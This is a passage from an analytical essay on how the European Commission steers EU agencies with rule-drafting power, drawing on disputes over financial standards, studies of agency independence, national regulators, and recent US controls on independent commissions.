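The Commission's reasons for changing a draft indicate whether it is checking the agency's legal work or replacing the agency's judgement with its own. Four disputes left a public record, though officials may have settled others privately.

In the payment-card dispute, the Commission accepted the EBA's accounting rules but proposed six amendments to the rest. One removed an exception that would have let card schemes and processors share staff for work on new products, because the Commission thought the 2015 law did not support it. Most of the others concerned policy or drafting. For instance, the Commission wanted to ban senior managers from moving between a scheme and a processor for two years. The EBA called this unduly restrictive and suggested one year,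 noting that EU law set that minimum in a comparable case involving auditors. It accepted some smaller changes, but it restored the exception for shared staff with clearer limits and rejected the Commission's amendments on shared directorships.

The EBA also had its own legal argument, and told the Commission that a number of its amendments went beyond the Commission's role. The 2015 law did not require schemes and processors to be separate companies and left that question to a review due in 2019. Several of the amendments assumed that the companies were already separate or should behave as if they were, so the EBA thought the Commission was settling a question that legislators had reserved for themselves.

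In its letter, the Commission implied that the EBA had ignored comments from before it submitted the draft. The EBA replied that it had explained its choice in the draft. Commission officials had evidently tried to change the text before they formally received it, and had failed on this point. This suggests that an agency can resist early pressure, at least when it is willing to argue in public afterwards.

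The 2016 dispute over derivatives was closer to a pure disagreement about policy. Derivatives are contracts whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate, and the parties often post collateral, called initial margin, in case one of them defaults. The three authorities wanted pension funds to spread this collateral across a range of government bonds and currencies. The Commission wanted to drop the requirement because it expected higher costs and more risk. Out-Law's *ESAs reject Commission amendments to technical standards for non-centrally cleared OTC derivatives* reports that the authorities refused and called the requirement "crucial" for reducing the risks to pension funds and their trading partners. The Commission could have presented its worry about costs as a question of proportionality, which recital 23 accepts as a reason for amendment, so the same objection can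 be legal or political depending on how the Commission phrases it.

By contrast, the Commission gave only legal reasons for rejecting a draft standard on subcontracting. The Digital Operational Resilience Act, or DORA, requires banks and other financial firms to manage the risks of their computer systems. It gave the three authorities a mandate to specify what firms must assess when a technology supplier passes important work to a subcontractor. The authorities submitted their draft on 17 July 2024, and the Commission rejected it on 21 January 2025, four days after DORA began to apply.

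The Commission objected to Article 5 of the draft, which covered the chain of subcontractors behind a supplier. As National Law Review's *European Commission Rejects Draft DORA RTS on Sub-contracting* (2025) explains, the Commission considered that the article exceeded the mandate because it contained requirements not specifically linked to the conditions for subcontracting. It asked for the article and the related recital to be removed and said it would adopt the rest. The authorities accepted the changes in full in EBA's *The ESAs acknowledge the European Commission's amendments to the technical standard* (2025), published on 7 March, agreeing that the text now fell within the mandate and urging the Commission to adopt it without further delay. The Commission did so on 24 March, in Delegated Regulation 2025/532.

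Removing Article 5 also made the standard less demanding for firms, and outsiders can't tell from the Commission's letter whether it wanted this too. But a legal objection is easier to check than a preference, since anyone can compare the draft with the mandate, and the authorities found nothing to contest.

Changes to the investor information document stalled before the Commission had a draft to judge. This document gives ordinary investors a short, standard description of a product's costs and risks. The three authorities had to submit the changes jointly, so all three boards had to approve them. In July 2020 the boards of the EBA and ESMA approved the text, but EIOPA's did not reach a qualified majority. The Commission asked for the changes again in December. EIOPA's board reconsidered the draft and approved it in early 2021, although some national authorities still had reservations. According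 to Structured Retail Products, the three authorities told the Commission that these national authorities had supported the text because of further details the Commission had provided in December.

The Commission openly persuaded enough members of an agency's board, by letter, to let a draft through, without raising a legal objection or a formal policy amendment. New information is a good reason to change one's vote, so the episode need not involve improper pressure. But it shows that the Commission can affect a draft before submission without having a vote on the board.

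### Proposed changes to the procedure

In December 2025 the Commission proposed a reform of EU capital markets that would give ESMA more direct power over firms and change how it makes rules. Regulation Tomorrow's *Commission proposes legislative package aimed at market integration and EU level supervision* (2025) reports that the Commission would gain the power to adopt an amending delegated or implementing act itself if ESMA did not provide a draft. The Commission can already write a standard after ESMA has missed two deadlines. The new power appears to make existing standards easier to update, which would make it harder for ESMA to keep an old rule in place by declining to revise it.

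Members of the Parliament have suggested involving the Commission more in ESMA's work. Markus Ferber, who leads the Parliament's work on the main proposal, published a draft report in June 2026. PwC Legal's *Examining the June 2026 Rapporteur reports on MISP* (2026) describes proposals to give the Commission a voting seat on ESMA's Board of Supervisors and to require ESMA to assess how its draft standards would affect competitiveness. One vote would rarely decide the outcome on a board with a member from every EU country, but the Commission would help to approve the same drafts it decides on. The ban on seeking to influence board members would also be harder to apply to the Commission if it were a member itself.

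None of this was law by early October 2026. Agence Europe's *EU27 say they are ready to reach a general approach* (2026) reported in July that finance ministers broadly supported agreeing on the Council's position in October. The Council of the EU (2026) gave the end of the year as the target for a final agreement with the Parliament.

### Medicines, energy, food and chemicals

Other EU agencies start rules or decisions in different ways, and the Commission has more freedom to depart from most of their texts. After the European Medicines Agency gives its opinion on a medicine, the Commission drafts the decision under the EU's 2004 medicines regulation and consults a committee of national representatives. The Commission can disagree with the agency without sending the opinion back for a new one, but it must attach a detailed explanation. The agency also assesses one product at a time, normally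 after a company applies, so it has more power to judge cases than to choose which rules to propose.

A 2019 reform gave the EU's energy agency, ACER, a larger part in drafting network codes, which are binding technical rules for cross-border energy grids. Before the reform, ACER wrote non-binding guidelines for each electricity code, and the association of grid operators drafted the code. ACER then gave an opinion on the draft and recommended it to the Commission once it was satisfied. If ACER disliked a clause, it had to persuade the operators to change it.

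Under the 2019 Electricity Regulation, ACER revises the grid operators' draft and sends its own version to the Commission within six months. This moved ACER closer to being a formal agenda-setter, because the Commission now receives the agency's wording. ACER gained this influence mainly from the grid operators. The Commission still decides whether to adopt the code and, unlike Article 10 for the financial authorities, the regulation does not require it to send the text back to ACER before changing it.

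The European Food Safety Authority is an informal agenda-setter for most of its work. Under the EU's general food law of 2002, the agency assesses risks scientifically, and the Commission, the national governments and the Parliament decide what to do about them. The agency can raise a concern by publishing an opinion on its own initiative. The decision-makers must take its findings into account, but they may also consider economic effects, tradition or whether inspectors could enforce a ban.

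The European Chemicals Agency has a similar advisory role when the EU restricts a dangerous substance. A national authority, or the agency at the Commission's request, usually prepares the case for a restriction. One of the agency's committees then assesses the risk, and another the costs and benefits to society. Under REACH, the EU's main chemicals law, the Commission then drafts the restriction and must explain any departure from the committees' opinions. The agency makes some binding decisions itself, such as ordering a company to supply missing safety data, but these apply to particular companies and substances and do not set general rules.

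## Do European agencies with this power face more intervention?

The main evidence that agencies with this power face more intervention comes from two studies by Eva Ruffing, a political scientist at Osnabrück University. She examined how many of an agency's proposals the European Commission adopts and how freely the agency forms its views beforehand. She concluded that the Commission adopts most proposals from agencies with formal agenda-setting power, but that these agencies lose some day-to-day independence. Agencies that only advise do not face this trade-off, she found. However, she compared few agencies, and the pattern could have other causes.

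### From three agencies to six

Ruffing's first study, *What price to pay?* (2021), covered the European Medicines Agency, ESMA and the energy agency ACER. *Keep your principals close, but your stakeholders closer* (Joosen, Verhoest and colleagues, 2026) summarises her findings: the Commission turned nearly all of the formal agenda-setters' proposals into EU rules, but these agencies had limited freedom to form their own preferences independently of the Commission. Ruffing calls their influence "overwhelming" and describes the Commission's intervention in their daily decisions as the price of that influence.

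Researchers can look for intervention that happened before a draft became public by reading the minutes of agency meetings. Joosen and colleagues looked for signs that the Commission had expressed an opinion on a proposal before the agency published it, an approach they say follows Ruffing's 2021 study. Minutes can reveal steering that a comparison of the draft with the final rule would miss. But they leave out phone calls, and they may not show whether an official was pressing for a different policy or pointing out a legal error.

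Some oversight may protect an agency's judgement. Gehring and Krapohl argued in 2007 that several layers of oversight committed the medicines agency and everyone else involved, including national governments, to following rules when making decisions. If a Commission official has to give scientific reasons for questioning an opinion on a medicine, the agency's experts can reply with scientific reasons of their own. Ruffing's less favourable account came more than a decade later. The agency's position may have changed in that time, or the researchers may judge the same kind of contact differently.

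The first study also can't show that agencies without drafting power would face less intervention, because Joosen and colleagues list all three agencies as formal agenda-setters. It can show only that the power and intervention occur together. The Commission might comment just as often on the work of agencies that only advise.

In *European (networked) agencies between independence and influence*, Ruffing (2022) compared six agencies, including some that only advise. The food and chemicals agencies were among the six. Her sources included annual reports, minutes from the medicines agency's scientific committee and ESMA's board, and the chemicals agency's opinions alongside related Commission documents. She found that agencies with formal agenda-setting power faced a trade-off between independence and influence, whereas those with informal power did not.

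This means that an adviser need not give up independence to gain influence, though informal agenda-setters do not necessarily have a lot of both. According to Rittberger and colleagues, for example, the food agency's recommendations on products such as genetically modified organisms often conflict with the preferences of the Commission and national authorities. The Commission can tolerate this more easily because it does not have to follow the advice.

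Ruffing also set out to test whether an agency's age, size or need for expertise affected the trade-off. In the published article, she identified the agenda-setting role and the use of networks as the central factors. Expertise still matters at the medicines agency, which knows far more about medicine than the Commission department that oversees it. Joosen and colleagues cite this gap, which Ossege (2015) and others describe, as a reason why the Commission may accept the agency's output.

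### What does a high adoption rate show?

An adoption rate near 100 per cent does not necessarily mean that an agency has great influence, because it includes both drafts on which the agency and the Commission agreed and drafts on which one of them gave way. The rate could be equally high whether the Commission usually defers to the agency or the agency to the Commission.

| What happened to 100 drafts | Agency A | Agency B |
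|---|---|---|
| Both sides agreed from the start | 60 | 60 |
| The agency gave way before submitting the draft | 30 | 7 |
| The agency kept its text and the Commission adopted it | 7 | 30 |
| The Commission rejected the draft | 3 | 3 |
| Adoption rate | 97% | 97% |
| Disputed drafts that the agency won | 7 of 40 (about 18%) | 30 of 40 (75%) |

Ruffing's trade-off fits Agency B better than Agency A. Agency B has accepted some intervention and has real influence, whereas Agency A has given up much of its independence and gained little in return.

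Joosen and colleagues interpret her findings in a way closer to Agency A. They write that agencies with a lot of authority get it "from not straying too far" from what the Commission wants. On this view, agencies have high adoption rates because they conform, so the rates are weak evidence of their ability to move the rules towards their own preferences.

The setter model helps to separate these interpretations. In the earlier example, the politician wanted a rule at 50 and the regulator wanted 75. If her officials steered the regulator all the way to 50, it gained nothing from its power to propose, however quickly she approved the draft. A regulator can therefore face heavy intervention and still have great influence only if the politician steers it partway, to a rule at 60 for example, or steers some drafts and leaves others alone.

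The high rates also have a legal cause. EU laws require the agencies to write many of these drafts and the Commission cannot act without them, so it eventually accepts almost all of them in some form, as Joosen and colleagues note. The payment-card standard became law too, after the EBA and the Commission had argued over its content for months. It would be counted as a success for the agency in a tally of adopted drafts, which would not show who won each point.

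An agency can also give way without any contact from the Commission. If its staff know that the Commission dislikes a 72-hour deadline, they may propose a week in the first draft. The minutes would contain no comment from the Commission, and the draft would pass easily. On Hanretty and Koop's definition, the staff would still have lost some independence. Researchers could look for this by asking staff which options they dropped and why, or by comparing early internal drafts with the version sent to the board.

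### How national regulators make steering harder

Many EU agencies rely on people who work for other organisations. Martinsen, Mastenbroek and Schrama explain that EU countries keep most of the responsibility for carrying out and enforcing EU policy, so networks of national authorities help the Commission improve the results. They use political scientist David Levi-Faur's term "networked agency" for an EU agency that builds such a network into its own structure as a board of regulators. Other scholars they cite regard some agencies as networks in disguise, which rarely take powers from national governments.

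Ruffing argues that an agency's ability to draw on its network's resources affects both its influence and its independence. In Joosen and colleagues' summary of the argument, agencies have more authority when they serve as a hub for national regulators, because the Commission has less reach over these regulators and less control over what they produce.

Suppose the Commission wants an agency to extend a reporting deadline from 72 hours to a week. If the agency's own staff write the draft, its officials can approach the director and the head of the drafting team. If experts from national authorities write it and the heads of those authorities vote on it, the Commission has to persuade people whose salaries and careers it doesn't control. They also bring data and experience from their own countries, so the agency needs less help from the Commission.

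In the dispute over the investor information document, EIOPA's national supervisors held up the draft for months, but the Commission eventually got it. ESMA also has a board of national supervisors, and the medicines agency relies on experts from national authorities, yet Ruffing finds the trade-off among formal agenda-setters. National networks therefore seem to reduce the Commission's control without removing it.

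Networks of national regulators may also expose an agency to influence from other politicians. A national regulator who resists the Commission might be following instructions from her own minister, in which case the agency has only replaced the Commission's direction with a national government's. This is partly why researchers disagree about whether the same arrangement protects an agency or makes it dependent. Rittberger and colleagues, for example, treat the medicines agency's reliance on nationally nominated experts as a limit on its independence. Their index measures independence from all of an agency's political principals, whereas Ruffing's argument about networks concerns control by the Commission specifically.

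### What the founding laws say about control

EU law protects rule-drafting agencies more strongly than any other kind. Rittberger and colleagues found this by scoring the founding laws of all 38 EU agencies, as amended, on 24 items such as how an agency chooses its head and whether another body can overrule its decisions. The agencies averaged 0.52 out of 1 for both decision-making independence and decision-maker independence, but the balance between the two varied with the agencies' tasks.

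| Main task | Number of agencies | Freedom over decisions | Protection of decision-makers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparing rules | 6 | Highest of the four groups | Highest of the four groups |
| Authorising products | 7 | Fairly high | Lowest of the four groups |
| Carrying out policy | 14 | Lower than the protection of decision-makers | Fairly high |
| Providing information | 11 | Lower than the protection of decision-makers | Higher than the freedom over decisions |

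Ruffing's account can still be right if the Commission relies on informal contact. Strong legal protection might encourage such contact by leaving officials fewer ways to give orders.

Rittberger and colleagues also found from the scores that principals formally control rule-drafting agencies more through the people who run them than through limits on their decisions. This fits Ennser-Jedenastik's argument that politicians who give up formal control have more reason to care about appointments. But the index covers only the written rules, so it cannot show whether EU politicians use their influence over appointments to change drafts.

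The medicines agency authorises products, and the leaders of agencies that do this have the least protection. Rittberger and colleagues link this to the cost that each decision can impose on a single producer. The Commission may watch the agency closely because of what it decides and how little protection its leaders have, whether or not it is a formal agenda-setter.

A comparison with ESMA and ACER gives Ruffing's explanation some support. Both work in fields where lawmakers gave agencies strong formal independence, and both mainly help to make rules. If the Commission intervenes heavily in all three agencies, their formal independence and type of task can't easily explain it, but their power to propose could. The comparison works only if all three hold the same kind of power, which the laws described earlier make doubtful.

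Legal protection may also matter less in practice than intended. Researchers disagree about whether the Commission, national governments and the European Parliament have less influence over agencies with more formal independence. Hanretty and Koop found such a link among national regulators, while Gilardi and Maggetti did not.

BEREC, the telecommunications agency, is an exception, with much less formal independence than the other rule-drafting agencies. Rittberger and colleagues suggest that governments may have felt less pressure to create a strong agency in telecommunications than in energy, banking or financial markets, which had been through crises, or that they may have disagreed more about who would gain and lose. Among the agencies that authorise products, the food agency is the only one whose people have more protection than its decisions. The study covers every EU agency, so there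 is no sampling error, but one unusual agency can noticeably change the average of a group of six or seven.

### Evidence from 532 drafts

Joosen and colleagues collected 532 drafts available by December 2023 from three financial authorities (the EBA, EIOPA and ESMA), the aviation safety agency and the railway agency. They list the financial authorities as formal agenda-setters, while the other two agencies only advise. They excluded opinions on individual medicines, foods and chemicals. They also excluded drafts without a public consultation, most of which made small changes such as correcting translation errors.

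They asked whether agencies gain authority with the Commission by engaging with companies, associations and other outsiders. An agency has authority, in their sense, when the Commission follows its proposal because it considers the content, or the procedure behind it, legitimate and reasonable. They could not observe the Commission's opinion directly, so they counted the days between an agency's proposal and the Commission's decision. They assumed that a quick decision meant the Commission was letting the proposal guide it.

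They then estimated how different features of a consultation affected the chance that the Commission would adopt a waiting draft on any given day. A draft with entirely positive agency replies to consultation comments had 2.3 times the daily chance of adoption of one with entirely negative replies. The share of businesses, the share of research organisations and the diversity of participants had no statistically significant effect by themselves.

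Joosen and colleagues argue that the Commission expects fewer compliance problems if an agency has listened to the people who must follow a rule. This would give the Commission a reason to adopt drafts other than having steered them. But they measured tone by counting positive and negative words in the agency's own report, which shows how responsive the agency appeared rather than how much it changed. A draft may also attract a friendly reply and a quick decision because it was already uncontroversial.

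Speed has the same weakness as the adoption rate, because the Commission might quickly approve a text it had already shaped. To check this, the researchers coded 388 sets of board minutes for opinions the Commission expressed before an agency published its proposal. Compared with when there was little such early control in the preceding year, the Commission was slower to adopt the draft at first when there was a lot, but became more likely to adopt it as time passed.

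If early involvement simply produced texts that the Commission liked, the Commission should have approved them faster from the start. Officials may involve themselves in difficult drafts, which need more time whatever the agency does, and their involvement may eventually help settle the disagreement. Or they may keep negotiating after the agency submits its text. The minutes show that the Commission comments on some drafts early, but they don't show which explanation is right. Many drafts lacked usable data on early control, so the researchers left it out of their main analysis. When they added it in a separate check, their results on consultations still held.

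Other causes of delay complicate the measure. The Commission was much slower when it was already reviewing other drafts from the same agency, particularly just after a new one arrived. It also took longer over proposals from agencies that had already submitted many. Joosen and colleagues warn against relying heavily on this last result, but suggest that experienced agencies may act more independently, so their proposals need more review. If that explanation is right, agencies with formal agenda-setting power may become harder to steer as they gain experience.

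The researchers also compared the wording of drafts with the Commission's final acts. At the aviation safety agency, drafts closer in wording to the final act also got quicker decisions, which supports their use of speed as a measure. They could not use this comparison to check the measure for the three financial authorities, which have the most formal power. Joosen and colleagues recommend detailed case studies to find out what the Commission changes and how far agencies anticipate what it would accept.

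Their minutes could help test Ruffing's claim if someone used them to compare early Commission control at formal and informal agenda-setters. But all three formal agenda-setters in the sample regulate finance and both advisers regulate transport, so a difference between the groups could come from the sector instead of the power to propose.

### Could something else explain the pattern?

Six agencies are too few to separate many possible causes. Sorting them only by whether they are formal agenda-setters and whether they have strong networks gives four combinations, with an average of one and a half agencies in each. Adding expertise, age and size, with two levels each, gives 32 combinations. The problem affects the whole field. In *EU-agencies in broader comparison* (2022), a panel description from the European Consortium for Political Research, Ruffing and Madalina Busuioc observed that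 single cases and small groups of agencies still dominated the research.

The results also depend on how researchers classify the agencies. Joosen and colleagues describe a formal agenda-setter as an agency whose draft the Commission can only adopt or send back. No agency in Ruffing's first study fits this description perfectly, though ESMA comes closest. The Commission can amend ESMA's standards after returning them, and it can depart from the medicines agency's opinion if it explains why. The current electricity law does not require it to return a network code to ACER before changing it. If the medicines and energy agencies were classed as advisers, much of the evidence for a difference between the two groups would come from ESMA alone.

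Ruffing uses a looser test, whether the Commission is "hardly allowed" to deviate from an agency's recommendations. Defending the classification on the grounds that the Commission rarely departs from these agencies' texts in practice, whatever the law permits, risks assuming the conclusion. The Commission may rarely depart from a text because it has already influenced it, and researchers who then labelled the agency a formal agenda-setter would be bound to find influence and intervention together. They can avoid this by classifying agencies from the legal procedure alone and measuring the Commission's behaviour separately.

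Political attention might produce both the power and the intervention. Ruffing and Weinrich, in *Explaining EU agencies' formal independence*, note that legislators often created or strengthened agencies after crises such as the financial crisis or the spread of BSE (mad cow disease). After a banking collapse, legislators may want an expert body to draft strict rules, and Commission officials may want to follow every detail of its work. The officials might have followed it as closely even if the agency could only advise. The same could happen to an AI regulator that a government creates after a serious accident.

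Lawmakers created the food agency after the BSE crisis but left decisions about how to manage risks to the Commission and other political bodies, which suggests that a crisis alone does not give an agency drafting power. Rittberger and colleagues explain that national governments broadly agreed on joint scientific assessment but disagreed sharply about what to do with the results. Political attention can therefore lead legislators to withhold drafting power as well as to grant it. This weakens a simple version of the crisis explanation, but attention may still explain the intervention at the agencies that did receive the power.

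Comparing the food and medicines agencies reduces this problem, because both assess products that affect public health. Joosen and colleagues count the medicines agency as a formal agenda-setter and the food agency as an adviser. If the Commission steers the medicines agency more, the difference in power is a plausible cause. But the food agency also has better-protected leaders and chooses its own experts, and either feature could make it harder to influence. If Ruffing is right about networks, the national experts at the medicines agency should make that agency harder to influence too.

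The causation might also be reversed. Rittberger and colleagues point out that principals can learn from an agency's behaviour and change its design later. Legislators who see that an agency consults the Commission and takes its concerns seriously may feel safe giving it more drafting power. Intervention would then help explain why the agency has the power, and a government that gave the same power to an unfamiliar agency could see a different result. An agency's reputation could also affect both intervention and power, since principals may hesitate to control a body that outsiders respect and may trust it with more work.

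A stronger test would follow one agency as its power changed, such as ACER, which gained a larger role in electricity network codes in 2019. Researchers could count the Commission's comments on ACER's work before and after the reform, and ask the people involved which changes they made in response. An increase soon after 2019 would support Ruffing's explanation, especially if the Commission did not also become more active in ACER's other work. If the comments had been just as frequent when ACER could only review the operators' drafts, the importance of energy policy would be a better explanation than the power to propose. The energy price crisis that began in 2021 would make later years harder to interpret, because it gave the Commission another reason to watch the agency closely.

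## Do national regulators show the same pattern?

There are many more national regulators than the six EU agencies that Ruffing compared, and many have full rule-making power. If power over rules attracts intervention, politicians should interfere most with the national regulators that have the most rule-making power. The large European studies don't test this directly, because they compare regulators by how well the law protects their independence. Recent disputes in the United States and Britain are more direct evidence. In some, politicians tried to control the rules, while in others they seem to have cared more about enforcement, party loyalty or economic growth.

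### Party allies in protected posts

Ennser-Jedenastik studied about 700 senior appointments to more than 100 regulators in 16 West European countries between 1996 and 2013. The regulators covered competition, financial markets, telecommunications, energy, food safety, medicines and the environment. He searched annual reports, press archives and biographical databases for the party ties of chief executives, their deputies and board members. He counted people as government allies if, for example, they had held office for a governing party, stood as its candidate, worked for its politicians or joined it.

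He then compared these ties with a score from 0 to 100 for how well the law protects each regulator's leaders, based on the parts of Gilardi's index that cover their appointment, terms and dismissal.

| Legal protection of the regulator's leaders | Appointments | Share that went to government allies |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth (26 or below) | 160 | 14% |
| Second fifth | 136 | 20% |
| Middle fifth | 148 | 22% |
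| Fourth fifth | 160 | 21% |
| Highest fifth (64 or above) | 147 | 35% |

The share hardly changes in the middle of the scale, so most of the difference comes from regulators with very weak or very strong protection.

Countries also differ widely in how far parties fill public posts with their allies. Ennser-Jedenastik found no government allies among the appointees in Denmark and Finland, but many in Austria, Belgium, Italy, France and Germany. He therefore used statistical models that control for a regulator's size and age, the year of the appointment and the strength of the rule of law. One also controls for other differences between countries, and another for differences between policy fields.

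In both models, the odds that an appointee is a government ally are roughly a third higher when the regulator has ten more points of legal protection. Between the lowest score in the data, 0, and the highest, 87, the estimated probability rises from 3 per cent to 26 per cent in the country model and 28 per cent in the policy-field model. The 3 per cent is below the raw 14 per cent because it is an estimate for an appointment with otherwise typical features, while the raw figure is the average for everyone in the lowest fifth. The odds of choosing an ally were nearly three times as high for a chief executive as for other senior posts, as one would expect if politicians use appointments to gain control.

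These results fit the reversed ally principle. But ministers had lost control over these regulators' leaders, which is different from losing control over the rules.

An AI regulator that adopts binding rules and one that only publishes advice would get the same score if both had heads with secure seven-year terms, so Ennser-Jedenastik's main results can't show which would attract more party allies. In an appendix, he used a score based on all five parts of Gilardi's index, including regulatory powers, and got very similar results. That makes the finding more robust, but the broader score mixes powers with budgets, staffing and reporting duties. Isolating the effect of rule-making would require comparing regulators with different powers but equally protected leaders.

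Ministers may give secure posts to party allies for reasons unrelated to the regulator's power to make rules. A minister who can't dismiss the head later has to choose carefully, even if the regulator only advises. A long, secure job is also a better reward for a loyal colleague, and an ally may still have influence there after the minister's party loses power.

Causation could also run the other way, because governments known for filling posts with party members may write stronger protections to reassure investors. Ennser-Jedenastik reduces this problem by showing that the pattern also holds among regulators within the same country. Governments may still give the strongest protection to the regulators that matter most, and also care most about who runs them. He accounts for staff numbers and policy field, but these capture only part of a regulator's importance.

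A party tie also does not prove that the appointee follows the party's wishes. Ennser-Jedenastik did not examine the regulators' decisions, and he left it to later research to determine whether partisan appointments change policy.

### Legal protection after the appointment

Once a head is in office, legal protection seems to help. Hanretty and Koop collected data on the careers of 321 chief executives at 87 regulators in 17 West European countries. They measured independence indirectly, by combining how often heads left with how often they left soon after a change of government. Heads with stronger legal protection tended to be more secure, after allowing for other features of the country.

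Formal independence had a modest effect. A typical difference in it (one standard deviation) went with an increase of about 0.2 in actual independence, on a scale where the typical difference between regulators was about 0.8. A one-standard-deviation difference in the rule of law, roughly the gap between Spain and the United Kingdom, had more than twice the effect. Hanretty and Koop calculated that for the Greek financial markets regulator to become as independent in practice as its German counterpart, Greece would have to respect the law as much as Norway does and also give the regulator one of the highest levels of formal independence in the sample.

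The result is also fragile. The simple correlation between formal and actual independence was close to zero (0.03), so the link appears only when the researchers compare regulators in otherwise similar conditions. The link also weakened when they counted departures within nine or twelve months of a change of government instead of six.

Low turnover might only mean that heads do what the government wants. To check this, Hanretty and Koop looked at the 26 heads who had served for at least twelve years. Eighteen led regulators where no head had left within six months of a new government taking office, and the biographies of the other eight did not suggest that they were obedient. One had led Britain's Office of Fair Trading for sixteen years, mostly under Conservative governments, and later sat in the House of Lords for Labour.

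These findings and Ennser-Jedenastik's can both be right, because they concern different moments in a head's career. If a minister gives a secure seven-year post to an ally, the regulator has a partisan head and low turnover. *Credibility Versus Control*, his related study of 300 chief executives, found that strong legal protection helped heads with ties to opposition parties keep their jobs, whereas such ties tended to shorten careers at weakly protected regulators. Legal protection may therefore stop a new government from dismissing the head it inherits, while giving all governments more reason to choose new heads carefully.

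Mark Thatcher's *The Third Force?* (2005) is also more reassuring about appointments. He examined regulators in four large European economies and found no large-scale attempts to politicise them. One explanation he considered is that governments had raised a lot of money by privatising utilities and opening their markets, and credible independence may have been worth the loss of control. But he did not test whether legal independence caused governments' restraint.

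The restraint may also have been temporary. *Reversing delegation* (Thatcher, 2022) describes elected officials who challenge the legitimacy of independent bodies and sometimes try to take back their powers. *National de-delegation in multi-level settings* (Rangoni, 2022) reports strong conflicts between politicians and national regulators, especially when problems arise in sensitive fields such as energy and communications. Those regulators had powers over competition, prices and services before the conflicts began, so controversy may explain when politicians intervene better than the regulators' powers do. Still, ministers would have less reason to attack a regulator that could not affect prices.

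*De facto independence after delegation* (Maggetti 2007), a smaller and more detailed study, compared 16 West European regulators and found that formal independence is neither necessary nor sufficient for actual independence. According to Hanretty and Koop's account of the study, the regulator's age, its membership of European networks and the number of veto players in the country mattered more. The result on networks resembles Ruffing's argument about EU agencies, except that here European colleagues seem to help a national regulator resist its own ministers.

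### White House review of draft rules

*Politicians, Regulators and Regulatory Governance* reports that American scholars mostly study what politicians do and regularly find heavy political influence over regulators, while European scholars mostly study the regulators themselves. It argues that the Americans may therefore overestimate political influence and the Europeans may underestimate it. The events of 2025 and 2026 make it hard to argue that American presidents have little influence over regulators, but they don't show what drew the president's attention.

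American presidents review rules through the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, which is part of their executive office. Since 1993, Executive Order 12866 has required most agencies to send it drafts of significant rules. Ballotpedia's *Executive Order* explains that the office also decides which rules count as significant. An agency submits its draft before publishing a proposal for public comment and again before issuing the final rule. The office normally has up to 90 days to consult other departments and discuss changes, and it can return a draft with written reasons.

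An agency with full rule-making power behaves more like a formal agenda-setter when its rules are subject to review, because it writes the text but needs someone else's approval. The comparison is imperfect, since White House officials can negotiate over the wording as well as accept or return the draft.

Until 2025, this procedure did not cover independent commissions such as the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer protection law. McGuireWoods' *Executive Order Extends Unprecedented Supervision to Independent Agencies* traces the exemption partly to *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 Supreme Court decision that let Congress stop presidents from dismissing FTC commissioners without a specified cause. President Trump ended the exemption on 18 February 2025 with Executive Order 14215, *Ensuring Accountability for All Agencies* (Federal Register, 2025), which covers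 much more than rules.

| Part of the agency's work | New White House control |
|---|---|
| Significant rules | The agency submits proposed and final texts for review before publication |
| Spending | The budget office can adjust funds for particular activities, or stop spending on them where the law allows |
| Plans | The budget office must clear the agency's strategic plan |
| Leadership | The budget office sets performance standards for the agency's head and reports to the president |
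| Legal positions | Staff must follow the president's and the attorney general's interpretations of the law |
| Regular contact | The chair consults White House offices regularly, and the agency appoints a White House liaison |

Rule-making power was clearly one reason for the order. Its opening section criticizes earlier presidents for letting independent agencies issue significant regulations without presidential review. But most of the other controls would affect even an agency that had never written a rule. The order also rests on a broader argument that the Constitution puts the whole executive branch under the president. The commissions had been making binding rules for decades, so their rule-making power cannot explain why a president took these steps in 2025.

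In the setter model, a politician who can easily block or change a finished draft has less reason to interfere earlier. The order does not fit this prediction well, because it gives the White House a right to review the finished text and also requires regular contact beforehand. The right of review may increase pressure on the drafting staff, because a White House liaison who suggests a milder rule is harder to ignore if her colleagues will review the text a few months later.

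The order exempts the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, when it sets interest rates and other monetary policy, but covers its supervision and regulation of financial institutions. Majone's credibility argument fits this division better than the importance of the decisions does, since investors who feared political control of interest rates could react quickly and at great cost to the government. If importance were the test, interest rates would not be exempt while most banking rules were covered, because they affect the economy at least as much.

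### Who can dismiss an American regulator?

White House review has less force if the president can't dismiss a commissioner who defies it. McGuireWoods pointed out that legal protection from dismissal might limit the order's effect unless the Supreme Court changed its mind about the 1935 precedent, which it did sixteen months later.

In March 2025, President Trump dismissed the FTC's two Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. The law allowed him to dismiss them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. He alleged none of these and told them that their continued service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. Slaughter sued and won in the lower courts. On 29 June 2026, six of the nine U.S. Supreme Court justices ruled for the president in *Trump v. Slaughter* and overturned what remained of *Humphrey's Executor*.

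The majority reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president, who must therefore be able to remove those who use it on his behalf. Chief Justice Roberts listed three of the FTC's powers as executive:

- It adopts rules with the force of law.
- It investigates companies and decides cases against them in its own proceedings.
- It sues companies in federal court and chooses which remedies to seek.

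Rule-making came first on the list, and the chief justice called it "executive through and through". But he also placed the power to sue at the core of executive authority, so a body that enforced the law and made no rules would probably lose its protection too.

The ruling formally covers only the FTC. The Congressional Research Service, in *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), expects it to extend to dozens of commissions, whose members the president can now probably remove without cause. The Court did not decide whether the president can directly dismiss lower-ranking officials appointed by an agency's leaders, or whether the ruling applies to certain specialised courts.

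After the judgment, Congress might still be able to protect the leaders of a body that only tests products and publishes its findings, though the Court did not say so. The justices observed that not every office Congress creates has executive power, and they cited an earlier case that contrasted the power to sue with powers "of an investigative and informative nature". The Court also did not consider a body that drafts rules for someone else to adopt. Such a body would fall between the FTC and a pure adviser, and lawyers could argue for or against Congress's power to protect its leaders.

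American constitutional law now contains a trade-off much like the one Ruffing found in Europe. The president can probably dismiss the leaders of a body that can bind companies, while the leaders of an advisory body might keep their protection from dismissal. Unlike the European trade-off, this one depends on how judges interpret the Constitution, and it would apply even to a president with no interest in an agency's rules.

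President Trump has dismissed members of advisory bodies as well as rule-making ones. In January 2025, he removed the three Democratic members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which reviews surveillance programmes and makes non-binding recommendations. According to the Congressional Research Service, he has dismissed dozens of officials from independent commissions, and members of at least eight agencies have sued. ABA Journal describes the FTC dismissals as part of a wider campaign to replace leaders whom the president saw as liberal with loyalists.

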